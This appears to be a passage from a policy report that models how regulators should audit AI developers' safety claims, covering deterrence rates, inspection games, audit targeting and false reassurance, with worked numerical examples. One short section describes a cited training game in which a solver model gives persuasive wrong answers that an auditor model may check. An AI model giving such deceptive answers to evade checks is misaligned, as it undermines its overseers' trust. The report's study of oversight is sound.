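Even auditing every claim cannot deter false ones unless the detection rate is at least *G*/(*G* + *W*). The numbers below use *G* = 100.

| Collectable assets *W* | Lowest detection rate that can deter | Share of claims the accurate auditor must audit | Share of claims the weak auditor must audit |
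|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| 25 | 80% | 100% | Cannot deter |
| 100 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 300 | 25% | 31% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 11% | 18% |

A developer with nothing to lose has an incentive to make false claims if the auditor sometimes misses them. Even if the auditor catches a false claim, the developer ends up no worse off than if it had told the truth.

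Only the ratio of what a developer can lose (*W*) to what it gains from a release (*G*) matters, so wealth by itself doesn't make a company easier to deter. A developer with 30 billion to lose and 10 billion to gain needs as much auditing as one with 300 million to lose and 100 million to gain. A low statutory cap on fines weakens deterrence most when a release is very profitable. If the law capped the fine at 1 and the release were worth 100, an auditor would need a detection rate of at least 99% to deter a false claim.

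Much of the deterrence comes from blocking the release. If the audit comes too late to stop the developer from earning *G*, the fine is the only sanction, and the required share of audits becomes *G*/(*s*·*W*). When *W* is 300, that is 42% for the accurate auditor and 67% for the weak one. If *W* is less than *G*, late audits can't deter false claims, however accurate the auditor is.

The formula assumes that a developer pays nothing if its false claim gets past the auditor. A lawsuit might still make it pay, although Guerreiro and colleagues note that damage can be hard to measure and to link to a particular model or developer. Lawsuits alone are not enough to deter false claims, but if the developer expected to lose 30 in court on average, the accurate auditor would need to audit 24% of claims instead of 31%.

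Brundage and colleagues write that rules allocating liability for AI harms can be pursued in parallel with auditing. Work on both can reasonably proceed at the same time, but the table suggests that they should be designed together, because an auditor accurate enough to deter false claims by a developer with 300 at stake may be useless for one with 25.

### Penalties that don't need money

A regulator can also punish a developer by taking away future business. Suppose a developer with *W* = 25 would lose two later releases, each worth 100 to it, if an auditor flagged its claim. Its total loss from a flag is 225 on top of the blocked release. The accurate auditor could deter it by auditing 38% of claims and the weak auditor by auditing 62%. Losing customers or staff after a flag has the same effect, even though nobody collects the money. These losses deter a developer only if it cares about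 later releases, and it may not if it is close to bankruptcy or believes that the current race decides everything.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a sanction of this kind. AI companies race to bring a new capability to market, and a company that skips safety work moves faster. Private regulators, licensed by the government, choose whether to invest in good detection methods. When a regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows that company to a fraction of a safe company's development speed. The slowed company may still overtake its rival, so the penalty is uncertain.

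In the model, companies see how good their regulator is before deciding how to behave. They may always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only when the regulator is good. The third response, the useful one, appears when the detection rate is high enough to make racing ahead unprofitable. Like the deterrence condition above, the model has a minimum detection rate below which companies ignore the regulator. It doesn't include false flags on safe companies, so it can't show how much a careless regulator would reduce the reward for being safe.

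### When the developer could make the claim true

The false-alarm rate *f* doesn't appear in the deterrence condition because the developer in that example has no honest way to release. Often it will have one. Suppose it can make the claim true by spending *k* on safety work. If it does the work, it earns *G* − *k* but still faces a chance *a*·*f* of a false alarm, which costs it *G* + *W*. If it doesn't, it saves *k* but faces a chance *a*·*s* of the same loss. Doing the work pays when

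*a* ≥ *k* / ((*s* − *f*)·(*G* + *W*))

When a developer cannot pay for the harm, how often audits are needed depends on the auditor's accuracy. Developers have a reason to do the safety work they claim only if skipping it makes them more likely to fail an audit. False alarms weaken deterrence by reducing that difference, since developers that did the work can fail too.

The threat of a lawsuit failed to make the developer take the precaution that cost 20. If the developer claims to have taken it, an auditor can check. With *W* = 300, the accurate auditor needs to audit 7% of such claims to deter false ones, and the weak auditor needs to audit 25%. The weak auditor therefore needs 3.5 times as many audits, compared with 1.6 times when the developer has no honest way to release.

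Using the accurate auditor costs about 1 per claim, counting fees and releases lost to false alarms. The precaution is worth a net 30 to society. Even a developer with only 25 to lose would take the precaution if the accurate auditor checked 23% of claims, or the weak one 80%. So a commissioner with poor auditors will have more success with claims about steps that cost a developer little than with claims that the developer could make true only by giving up the release.

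### Rare audits and large fines

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people decide whether to break the law by weighing the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from this idea of a "rational offender" in its work on training AI models.

Under Becker's approach, the cheapest way to deter false claims is to audit rarely and fine heavily, because detection costs money while a fine only transfers it. If a developer could pay a fine of 10,000, the accurate auditor would need to audit only 1.2% of claims and the weak auditor 2%, so the difference in their quality would hardly matter.

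Limited liability caps the fine at *W*. Once the fine reaches that cap, the commissioner can increase deterrence only by auditing more often, auditing more accurately or using a non-monetary penalty. Accuracy is most valuable when penalties are weakest. With *W* = 300, replacing the weak auditor with the accurate one reduces the cost of deterrence from 17.5 to 4.7 per claim, including fees and lost releases.

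In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, auditing can deter false reports without a fine. A borrower knows how much a project has earned, and the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. In the best arrangement without random inspections, the borrower owes a fixed repayment, and the lender inspects only when the borrower reports that it can't pay. The borrower gains nothing by lying, because every report that would excuse it from the full repayment leads to an inspection.

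In this report's terms, Townsend's lender has *W* = 0, *s* = 1 and *a* = 1, the only combination in which blocking the gain is just enough to deter a false claim. If the auditor can miss any false claims, blocking the gain is no longer enough. Part of Townsend's lesson still applies, though. A commissioner should audit statements that benefit whoever makes them, and has little need to audit a developer's admission that its own model is dangerous.

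*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an auditor's detection rate and choice of controls matter more than how often audits take place. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and catches 80% of the deficiencies in the ones checked. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 32% in one annual audit and 69% over three.

The formula doesn't quite support that, because doubling the detection rate has the same effect on the result as doubling the number of controls. The argument depends instead on the authors' expectation that automated checks will improve detection at almost no cost. That may be true of routine data controls, but it is less plausible for a claim about what a frontier model can't do, where better detection may require months of expert work. The three-year figure also assumes that errors in the yearly audits are independent.

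### If everyone is honest, why keep auditing?

The deterrence condition assumes that the commissioner can commit to an audit rate. Without that commitment, the commissioner has a reason to stop auditing once deterrence works. If the accurate auditor audits 31% of claims and no developer makes a false one, each audit costs 5 and finds nothing except false alarms, which waste another 10 on average. The commissioner would save money by stopping, but developers would notice and start making false claims again, which would give the commissioner a reason to resume auditing.

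Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Its equilibrium, the point at which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, involves chance on both sides:

1. The commissioner audits just often enough that a developer with a false claim gains nothing on average from making it. This is the rate from the deterrence condition, 31% for the accurate auditor and 50% for the weak one.
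2. Developers make false claims just often enough that an audit exactly repays its cost. The share of false claims therefore settles at the lower end of the range in which an audit pays, which is 1.9% with the accurate auditor and 6.6% with the weak one.

The share of false claims depends on the commissioner's costs and benefits, not on the developer's assets. If *W* rose from 300 to 1,000, the audit rate with the accurate auditor would fall from 31% to 11%, but 1.9% of claims would still be false. Tougher penalties therefore reduce spending on audits without reducing the share of false claims.

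Agarwal and colleagues derive the same pattern for AI models. In their game, a "solver" may answer a question with a persuasive wrong answer, and an "auditor" decides whether to check. In equilibrium, the solver's rewards and punishments determine how often the auditor checks. How often the solver gives a persuasive wrong answer depends on the auditor's reward for a catch, its cost of checking and its penalty for a false alarm. A commissioner that can't commit therefore has to change the auditor's incentives if it wants fewer false claims.

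Lowering the price of audits has a limited effect on false claims. If the accurate auditor worked for free, the share of false claims would fall only from 1.9% to 1.2%, because each audit would still risk holding back a safe system. With the weak auditor, it would fall from 6.6% to 5.7%. If the accurate auditor kept its price but never raised a false alarm, the share would fall to 0.6%.

The value of commitment can be worked out too. Suppose that 10% of developers have systems that are unsafe and can't be fixed.

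| | Accurate auditor | Weak auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims audited | 31% | 50% |
| Share of claims that are false without commitment | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| Developers with unsafe systems that claim safety, without commitment | 17% | 64% |
| Value to society per system, without commitment | 73 | 26 |
| Value to society per system, with commitment | 86 | 74 |

A weak auditor with a binding commitment does about as well as an accurate auditor without one, because the commitment keeps unsafe developers from applying. Someone who has every claim checked, with no fine to deter developers, gets 56 per system with the accurate auditor and 8 with the weak one.

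If only 5% of developers had unsafe systems, the weak auditor would not deter any false claims without a commitment to audit. Even if all of those developers lied, its audits would be worth less than they cost, so the commissioner would never audit, and the developers would know this.

### What commitment requires

A commissioner could commit by setting aside money for a fixed number of audits and choosing the claims at random, or a law could require it to do so. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the party ordering audits can instead announce a rule that bases the chance of an audit on the overall pattern of reports it receives, rather than committing to a single rate. For example, a sudden rise in favourable reports could lead to more audits.

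To deter false claims, the commissioner must commit both to auditing and to acting on the results. With perfect deterrence every claim is true, so every flag is a false alarm. A commissioner that knows this will want to waive the fine and allow the release, and deterrence fails if developers expect that. Without commitment, about 87% of the accurate auditor's flags would still be false alarms, and few courts would take everything a company owns on that evidence.

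A second, more careful investigation before any fine would make this easier to defend. It would reduce the false-alarm rate but also let some guilty developers go, so *s* and *f* should describe the whole process up to the final decision. The burden that false alarms place on honest developers is a separate harm.

Paying auditors for each false claim they find makes the commitment problem worse, because their income disappears when developers behave. Bova and colleagues find that such "Bounty Incentives" fail to sustain good regulators. They instead recommend "Vigilant Incentives", under which the government pays regulators unless it discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This rewards regulators for keeping companies honest. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government needs considerable skill of its own to discover these misses.

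If the commissioner kept the fines, it would keep auditing, but it would also have a reason to prefer an inaccurate auditor. With the accurate auditor, a fine of 300 for each false alarm would bring in an average of 30 per audit even if every developer were honest. That would cover the fee and the value of lost releases and leave a profit of 15.

Agarwal and colleagues take another approach to their unstable game, by continually changing the rewards as the two models learn. This reduced hallucinations (confident wrong answers) on programming benchmarks by as much as 52% in experiments with a small language model. The method relies on the models adjusting gradually during training. A company that can study the commissioner's pattern and plan around it may adjust much faster, so the result is weak evidence for regulating companies this way.

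### When the developer controls the evidence

So far, we have assumed that the detection rate depends only on the auditor. In practice, the developer can also influence it by deciding which records to keep and whom the auditor may interview. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether an operator has removed the influence of particular data from an AI model. In these audits, the chance of detection depends on both how intensively the auditor inspects and how strict a deletion standard the operator chose.

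Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, examine what happens when a seller of AI systems controls part of the evidence. The seller chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. A customer that would find it expensive to switch sellers monitors less, because it is less able to act on bad news.

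The seller makes its system just auditable enough to meet the customer's purchasing requirements, because any further openness would cost money and increase the chance of a penalty. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when the seller meets those requirements but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

Their remedy is independent auditing that the seller can't obstruct. They measure it by Δ, the amount it adds to the seller's exposure to enforcement, and prove that proxy compliance disappears at any level of switching cost once

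Δ ≥ *k*ₑ·*e*ᶠᵇ / (*λF*)

Here *k*ₑ reflects the cost of reducing harm, *e*ᶠᵇ is the socially best level of effort, and *λF* is the size of the penalty. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because existing openness and the customer's own monitoring also create some exposure.

In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the seller makes no effort and zero if it makes the best effort. With high switching costs and no independent audits, expected harm is 0.37. Making it easier to switch sellers reduces it to 0.27. Adding independent audits with Δ = 1 reduces it to zero, and the exact threshold for reaching zero is Δ = 0.419. These figures are illustrative, and Δ is an index of exposure, so 0.419 doesn't mean auditing 42% of systems.

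This example sets the penalty equal to the full harm and assumes the seller can pay it. If the seller's liability is limited to 30% of the harm, the same ratio as *W* = 300 to *H* = 1,000, the exact threshold rises from 0.419 to 1.82. No audit can reach that threshold if exposure is read as a probability, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Even certain punishment would make the seller supply only half the best level of effort, leaving expected harm at 0.3. The audit right that Burnat and Davidson call the strongest single lever in their model therefore needs either a penalty the seller can pay or the power to stop the system's use.

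Burnat and Davidson also find that liability tied directly to harm increases the seller's effort without depending on evidence that the seller controls. That is an advantage over fines for failed audits, but both are limited by what the seller can pay.

In a law article on frontier AI, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and "in certain respects perverse", especially because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. The article calls for government institutions or credibly neutral outside experts with the power to ensure that developers investigate. An auditor with that power would check how hard the developer had looked for problems as well as what it reported finding.

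### When a developer is unsure about its own system

A developer may suspect, without being sure, that its safety claim is false and hope that the auditor misses the problem. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar gamble inside technology companies. An engineer proposes a feature, knowing more about its quality than the company does. The company tests it on real users and launches it if the measured result is high enough. Because the test is noisy, some harmful features pass.

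A company can pay an engineer a bonus for each launch, a share of the feature's long-run value, or both. A bonus alone can encourage engineers to test poor features, since a poor feature might pass by luck and earn the bonus. A share of the value would solve this if the engineer also bore a share of every loss. But limited liability caps how much the company can take from the engineer, so sharing the value can also encourage tests of poor features.

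Liu and colleagues judge a contract by the fraction of the company's ideal profit that it guarantees, whatever the engineer privately knows. When features are good by default and the engineer's liability is tightly capped, no contract of this type guarantees the company any of that profit. With a somewhat looser cap, the only contract that leads to efficient testing combines a bonus with a share. With a loose cap, a share alone is enough.

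Developers submitting systems for audit face much the same incentives. Suppose that every claim must pass an audit, that the developer pays the full cost of 5 and faces no penalty for failing, and that it owes up to 300 if a system that passes later causes harm. With the accurate auditor, the developer profits from submitting if it thinks its claim is less than 65% likely to be false, but society gains only if that probability is below 29%. With the weak auditor, the two limits are 38% and 11%. Between the limits, developers will submit systems that they have good reason to distrust.

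With the accurate auditor, a fine of about 154 for failing the audit would make the developer's limit equal to society's. The largest possible fine would be too high here. A fine of 300 would lower the developer's limit to 16%, and developers would hold back systems that were worth auditing. The maximum fine suits a developer that knows its claim is false, but a developer that is merely unsure should face a smaller fine, and a commissioner often can't tell which it is dealing with.

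## Which developers and which claims should be audited?

Few commissioners can afford to audit every claim, and which ones they should choose depends on what the audit is for. An audit meant to inform a decision should cover claims where the result might change that decision, while one meant to deter false claims should cover those a dishonest developer would want to make. These aims can conflict. Auditing a developer that everyone trusts is unlikely to change a decision, but the developer may be trustworthy only because it might be audited.

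### Audits that inform

The table shows what an audit is worth, before subtracting the fee of 5, for three hypothetical developers whose safety claims have a 1%, 5% and 30% chance of being false. The stakes are those of the running example (*B* = 100, *H* = 1,000).

| Auditor | Detection rate, false-alarm rate | Prior of 1% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50%, 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
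| Accurate | 80%, 10% | 0 | 30.5 | 3 |
| Very accurate | 95%, 5% | 4.6 | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Perfect | 100%, 0% | 10 | 50 | 70 |

The accurate auditor is worth hiring only for the developer whose claim has a 5% chance of being false. For the developer at 1%, a flag would raise that chance to only 7.5%, below the 9.1% threshold, so the release would go ahead anyway. For the developer at 30%, a clearance would lower it to 8.7%, which justifies release, but so narrowly that the audit is worth less than its fee.

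The most suspect developer is therefore the best one to audit only when auditors are accurate enough. The very accurate auditor is worth more at 30% than at 5%, because its clearance can allow a release that the commissioner would otherwise have blocked. Better accuracy makes more targets worth auditing and also changes which ones should come first.

Each claim has its own prior, and priors can differ widely even among one company's claims. If a model fails even the easy versions of a test for a dangerous skill, its developer has good grounds to say the model lacks that skill. The developer has much weaker grounds once the model has reached the test's ceiling, as Opus 4.6 had on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work.

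### Audits that deter

In Townsend's lending model, the lender inspects only borrowers who say they can't pay, because a borrower could gain by making that claim falsely. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) applies similar reasoning to a tax collector who can learn a person's wealth only by paying for an audit and can never take more than the person has. The collector announces the tax for each declared level of wealth, the chance of an audit, and how much they will take after one. Border and Sobel look for schemes that raise a given revenue with as little auditing as possible.

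In these schemes, the chance of an audit falls as declared wealth rises, and the collector never audits the highest declaration. In an example with three levels of wealth, the best scheme audits 60% of the lowest declarations, 20% of the middle ones and none of the highest. The collector audits low declarations most often because richer people would like to make them falsely. More generally, Border and Sobel prove that there is no reason to audit a report nobody else would be tempted to make.

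A developer is tempted to report that its system is safe. Suppose it can give its system one of three risk ratings. A high rating rules out release, a moderate rating allows a restricted release worth 60 to the developer, and a very low rating allows a full release worth 100. If courts can collect 300 from the developer, the deterrence condition requires the accurate auditor to check none of the high ratings, 21% of the moderate ones and 31% of the very low ones. Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated R&D would belong in the last group.

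The same logic applies to licence agreements. Ball and Pekkarinen (2024), in *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification*, find that the seller of a licence should charge a royalty up to a cap and audit only buyers who claim to owe less than the cap, since the others already pay the maximum. The optimal cap is higher when audits are cheaper, so the seller audits a wider range of reports.

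In Border and Sobel's model, audits are usually random, and honest people who are audited get a rebate. The rebate makes honesty more attractive, so the collector can audit less. But the collector knows before the audit that it will find nothing and have to pay the rebate. Border and Sobel compare this to brigands promising to take nothing from honest villagers after paying for an audit. If the only believable promise is to take everything after an audit, the collector can do as well as possible without randomizing.

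Border and Sobel assume that taxpayers care only about average income. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, credits Mookherjee and Png (1989) with showing that random audits can also be best when the person audited is risk-averse. When Border and Sobel consider risk-averse taxpayers, they still find no reason to audit unattractive reports, but they cannot say whether the chance of an audit always falls as declared wealth rises.

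### Checking only those who ask for more

A commissioner can also let developers choose between modest treatment without an audit and better treatment with a risk of being audited. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) models a regulator that gives carbon permits to several firms but has the staff to audit only some of them. Each firm wants as many permits as possible, and only the firm knows how many the regulator would ideally give it.

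In the best scheme, a firm can take a basic allowance and face no audit. The regulator randomly audits firms that ask for more, and a larger request brings a higher chance of an audit. An audited firm gets its full request if the audit confirms it and nothing if the audit exposes a lie. A firm that asks for more but isn't audited gets less than it requested, which makes exaggeration less profitable.

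That last feature would also reduce the number of audits needed for AI developers. Suppose a developer that claims very low risk gets the full release, worth 100, only after passing an audit, and otherwise gets the restricted release, worth 60. With *W* = 300, the accurate auditor then needs to check 21% of very low ratings instead of 31%. However, some safe systems would get a narrower release than they deserve.

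Ahmadzadeh studies a regulator that can't use fines or payments at all. It sets pollution limits for a firm that knows how strict a limit it could tolerate, and the firm can shut down if it dislikes the result. If the regulator can commit to everything in advance, it sorts firms into as many as three groups:

- The cleanest firms all get the same limit, without inspection.
- Firms in the middle face a chance of inspection, and honest ones get a more generous limit after it.
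- The dirtiest firms are left out, because inspecting them or making the rules lenient enough to keep them would cost too much.

The regulator never inspects a whole range of firms with certainty, because it could always save money by inspecting slightly less and adjusting the limits to keep firms honest.

Random inspection loses its advantage when the regulator can't fully commit. If it can commit to the limits but not to inspections, its best policy is to inspect certain reports every time. It makes this believable by setting an impossibly strict limit for any firm that sends such a report and escapes inspection. The firm would then shut down, which the regulator doesn't want, so the regulator inspects. If it can commit to inspections but not to limits, it may have to inspect some dirty firms it would rather leave out, and it does no better than in the previous case and sometimes worse.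 With no commitment, random inspection is still possible, but the regulator prefers definite rules.

Random audits are therefore worth setting up for an AI regulator only if developers believe both the odds of being audited and the promised reward for passing. A regulator that might give in to political pressure after an audit would do better to publish a list of claims that always trigger an audit.

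### When penalties are limited

Some developers have too little money within reach of the courts for a reasonable audit rate to deter them. They could change this by putting up money in advance. *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) models a citizen and a state dividing the citizen's wealth, where the state can seize only what the citizen hands over or what someone proves to exist. The more the citizen hands over at the start, the less the state searches for proof. In this model, random audits are always better than a fixed rule.

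By the same reasoning, a developer with only 25 to lose could deposit another 275 before making its claim. The accurate auditor would then need to check 31% of such claims instead of all of them. A start-up may not have 275 to deposit and might need an insurer or investor to provide it.

Kattwinkel and Preusser also let the citizen look for proof first, and the state searches only if the citizen produces none. This divides the work of checking between them, but it works because proof in their model is always genuine, and evidence from a developer may not be. For example, Anthropic's survey of its own staff looked like proof until METR asked about the missing answer.

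Another response to weak penalties is to reduce the reward for exaggeration. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study competitors for a prize when the winner faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. With many competitors, the best method is to draw the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold and some of those below it. With few, the highest claim wins, but the rules limit how high or low a claim can be. Frontier AI has few developers, so a commissioner might cap the reward for claiming low risk, for example by treating "extremely low risk" no better than "very low risk".

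### Choosing between rivals

Sometimes developers compete for a single prize, such as a government contract. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) gives the best way to award such a prize when every candidate wants it, no money changes hands, and a check reveals a candidate's true value. The organisation awarding the prize picks a favourite and a threshold. If no rival's claimed value, minus the cost of a check, is above the threshold, the favourite wins unchecked. Otherwise, the organisation checks whichever candidate has the highest claimed value after subtracting that cost, and the candidate wins if the claim is true.

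Suppose there are two developers, and each one's value to a government is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If a check costs 8, the favourite wins without one unless its rival claims more than 40. If a check costs 2, that threshold falls to 20. Cheaper checks therefore lead to more checking, but the government still checks only when the rival's claim exceeds the threshold.

The best favourite is a candidate who is likely to be good, whose value is fairly certain, or who is expensive to check. The second criterion matches the rule for informative audits because, as Ben-Porath and colleagues explain, checking brings less benefit when there is less uncertainty. The third could cause problems with AI developers, because checking costs are fixed in the model but a real developer can raise its own by keeping poor records or restricting access. A developer shouldn't become the favourite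 by doing so.

### What happens when auditors make mistakes

None of these models, in its main version, includes an auditor who flags an honest claim. Kattwinkel and Preusser allow a search for proof to fail, so their auditor can miss a lie but can't accuse anyone wrongly. Ball and Pekkarinen assume perfect audits but show they can relax the assumption. The others assume an audit reveals the truth.

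False alarms undermine the appealing result that honest parties welcome audits. In the scheme where an unaudited developer gets a restricted release worth 60, an honest developer with *W* = 300 that is audited by the accurate auditor gains 100 nine times out of ten and loses 300 otherwise. That averages 60, so it has no reason to prefer either the audit or the restricted release. With the weak auditor, it loses 20 on average. When auditors are poor, an honest developer would rather stay out of the pool, even if it gives up its chance of a full release.

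Inaccurate audits can also make developers' reports useless as a guide to whom to audit. Ahmadzadeh contrasts the pollution model with one by Banks (1989), in which an agency asks for a budget, inspection is imperfect and the party granting the budget can't commit. In the only equilibrium of Banks's model, every agency makes the same request, so the request conveys nothing. The two models differ in other ways, so inspection errors may not fully explain the result. Still, a commissioner with a weak auditor should not readily assume that a modest claim comes from a modest developer.

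### Dividing a fixed budget

When audits are meant to inform, a commissioner should rank claims by the value of auditing them per unit of cost, then work down the list until the money runs out or the next audit isn't worth its fee. The example below has five developers with different priors and stakes, and every audit costs 5.

| Developer | Prior | *B*, *H* | Value of accurate audit | Value of weak audit |
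|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1,000, 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5% | 200, 2,000 | 61 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 50, 500 | 30.5 | 6.5 |
| D | 30% | 200, 2,000 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 10% | 5, 50 | 3.05 | 0.65 |

If the commissioner can afford two accurate audits, it should choose B and C. If it can afford a third, it should add D. A and E are never worth auditing. With the weak auditor, only C is worth auditing.

Auditing Developer A is worth nothing, even though its stakes are by far the largest. If benefit and harm both grow tenfold, so does the value of an audit, so raising both equally can't make a worthless audit worthwhile. When the harm is ten times the benefit, the accurate auditor can change a decision only if the prior is between 1.2% and 31%, however large the stakes. For the weak auditor, the range is 5.7% to 12.3%.

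Deterrence calls for a different calculation because an audit rate that is slightly too low may deter nobody. Suppose four developers would each gain 100 from a false claim. If caught, they would forfeit that gain and lose a further 25, 100, 300 and 1,000 respectively. The commissioner can afford one audit, which would catch 80% of false claims. Giving each developer a 25% chance of being audited deters only the one with 1,000 to lose. Giving that developer about an 11% chance and the one with 300 to lose about a 31% chance deters both. The remaining 57% is just short of the 62.5% needed to deter the developer with 100 to lose. If the auditor caught 90% of false claims, one audit could deter all three.

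Deterring the poorest developer from lying takes an audit every time, which is nearly as much auditing as the other three need together. If all four are equally likely to lie, the poorest should get priority only if an unsafe release by it would do about as much harm as unsafe releases by the other three combined. Auditing a developer too rarely to deter it still catches some false claims.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* extends this to budgets too small to deter every lie. The commissioner decides on the largest average gain, *u*, that it will let a liar make, then audits each type of report just often enough to keep the gain down to *u*. That paper's audits never miss a lie. Allowing for misses and for limited assets, the audit rate becomes

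*a* = (*G* − *u*) / (*s*·(*G* + *W*))

If *u* is zero, this is the ordinary deterrence condition. If *u* is higher, developers whose honest options are worth more than *u* still tell the truth, and the rest lie. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* assumes that indifferent participants do whatever is worst for the commissioner. It finds that adjusting audit rates to the overall pattern of reports has no advantage under certain conditions, including that no participant is large enough to affect the pattern. Frontier AI, with about a dozen developers, doesn't meet that condition.

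The commissioner can also use the formula to divide audits among one developer's claims. Suppose a developer with *W* = 300 makes three claims that would be worth 100, 50 and 10 to it if they were false and nobody noticed. Deterring all three lies would take an average of about 0.53 accurate audits per set of claims. If the commissioner can afford only 0.3, it should audit the first claim 22% of the time, the second 8% and the third never. Lying about either of the first two then gains the developer about 29 on average, so it has no reason to choose the third, which would gain it only 10.

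*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) finds this pattern in a model of, for example, a hospital auditing which patient records its employees open. The hospital ignores records that a dishonest employee wouldn't choose and spreads its audits so that the rest are equally tempting. But the employee in the model can pick only one target, while a developer could make all three false claims at once and benefit from the neglected one without risking an audit of it.

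### A few deep audits or many shallow ones

Tax authorities have moved towards shallow audits. By 2023, about 85% of audits in the United States were done by post. A face-to-face audit there costs $6,418 on average and an audit by post $564, according to figures cited by Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025).

Whether a similar trade would work for AI depends on how much the developer has to lose. At the same ratio of prices, a shallow audit would cost 0.44 in the running example instead of 5. Suppose it detects 20% of false claims. For a developer with 1,000 to lose, checking 45% of claims this way would deter false ones, and fees would average 0.20 per claim, compared with 0.57 for the accurate auditor. For a developer with 300 to lose, even checking every claim this way would not be enough, because the audit would have to detect at least 25% of false claims.

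Even for the richer developer, shallow audits are cheaper overall only if they flag fewer than about 3.3% of true claims, because false alarms block safe releases. Shallow audits that stay below this rate are best for developers with plenty to lose, but developers with little to lose need deep audits.

### Why some audits should be random

Choosing audits entirely at random wastes money. The economists Reinganum and Wilde found that tax authorities raise more revenue at less cost by auditing returns below a cutoff than by auditing a random selection (reported in Engineering & Science, 1986). Random selection can still be useful once a commissioner has narrowed the list of candidates.

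The first reason to keep some random auditing is that if the targets are predictable, every other developer knows it can lie safely. Developer A is not worth auditing for information because the prior probability that its claim is false is 1%, but that probability may be so low because Developer A thinks it could be audited. If it would lose ten times as much from being caught as it would gain from a false claim, an 11% chance of an accurate audit is enough to deter it. At the stakes of the running example, auditing at that rate costs about 1.7 per claim, including the fees and the safe releases held back by mistake.

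Random audits also test the commissioner's judgment. A commissioner that audits only the developers it suspects will never find out that the trusted ones are worse than they seem. Suppose it picks 20 claims at random from a group in which it believes 1% of claims are false, and investigates every flag until the truth is clear. If it is right about the group, it has about a 15% chance of finding at least one false claim. If the true rate is 20%, it has a 97% chance. Twenty audits are too few to measure the rate precisely, but they can reveal an error that large.

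The share of audits chosen at random should depend mainly on deterrence, because developers who aren't targeted must still face a high enough chance of audit to keep them honest. The commissioner will be tempted to drop these audits, since they will seldom find anything. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that, for income tax, a government can do as well as if it could fully commit to an audit policy by delegating that policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals.

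### Should the largest developers always be audited?

A simple alternative is to audit every developer above a certain size or revenue. Anyone can apply this rule without estimating a prior. Size is also a reasonable guide to the stakes, since a large developer's systems reach more people. It is a reasonable guide to how much the courts could collect, too.

The size of the stakes doesn't show how likely a claim is to be false. Among the five developers above, a rule of auditing the two with the largest stakes would choose A, where an audit is worth nothing, and either B, where it is worth 61, or D, where it is worth 6. Auditing B and C instead is worth 91.5. The rule would also treat a large developer's admissions of high risk, which need no audit, the same as its reassuring claims, which might need one badly.

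Large developers' ability to pay is a weak reason to audit them more often. A developer with more to lose needs fewer audits to deter it, unless it also has more to gain from a false claim. A rule that requires audits only above a certain size may exempt the start-ups that are hardest to deter with fines. It also gives a developer just below the threshold a reason to stay there or to move risky work into a smaller company.

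Size is more useful for ruling out audits that could never be worth their fee. If *H* is ten times *B*, a fee of 5 is not worth paying at any prior for the accurate auditor when *B* is below about 8, or for the weak auditor when *B* is below 27.5. A commissioner could exempt developers below a minimum *B* from informative audits and choose among the rest by claim and prior. It should set that minimum lower when its auditors are more accurate.

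## Can an inaccurate audit do more harm than none?

An inaccurate audit can do more harm than none because its effects go beyond one decision by one well-informed person. Customers may take a pass as proof of safety. False alarms harm honest developers, dishonest ones can prepare for the test, and somebody has to investigate every flag. If the audit informed only a single decision by a commissioner who knew the auditor's error rates, it should waste no more than its fee, because the commissioner could ignore any result too weak to act on.

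### False reassurance

Suppose a flag stops a release, and a pass leads people to use the system *m* times as much as they would have without an audit. If harm is proportional to use, expected harm is *p*·*H* with no audit and *m*·*p*·(1 − *s*)·*H* with one. The audit therefore increases expected harm if

*m* > 1 / (1 − *s*)

For an audit to do more harm than no audit, use would have to grow more than fivefold with the accurate auditor, but only more than double with the weak one. The prior and the false-alarm rate don't affect these thresholds, because only false claims lead to harm and the auditor stops the same share of them however common they are.

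If the claim had a 5% chance of being false before the audit, a pass still lowers that chance to about 1.2% with the accurate auditor and 3.6% with the weak one. It is a mistake to treat a pass from either auditor as proof that the claim is true.

Wider use also brings more benefit, so a rise in expected harm doesn't always leave society worse off. At *p* = 5%, a release is worth 45 on average without an audit. After a pass, the same amount of use is worth about 87 with the accurate auditor and 60 with the weak one.

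An audit can leave society worse off when a pass adds harm without adding much benefit. Suppose an unsafe system causes 1,000 in harm if customers run their own tests and 2,000 if they don't. If they stop testing after a pass from the weak auditor, expected harm is 50, the same as with no audit, but false alarms reduce the benefit to society by 28.5.

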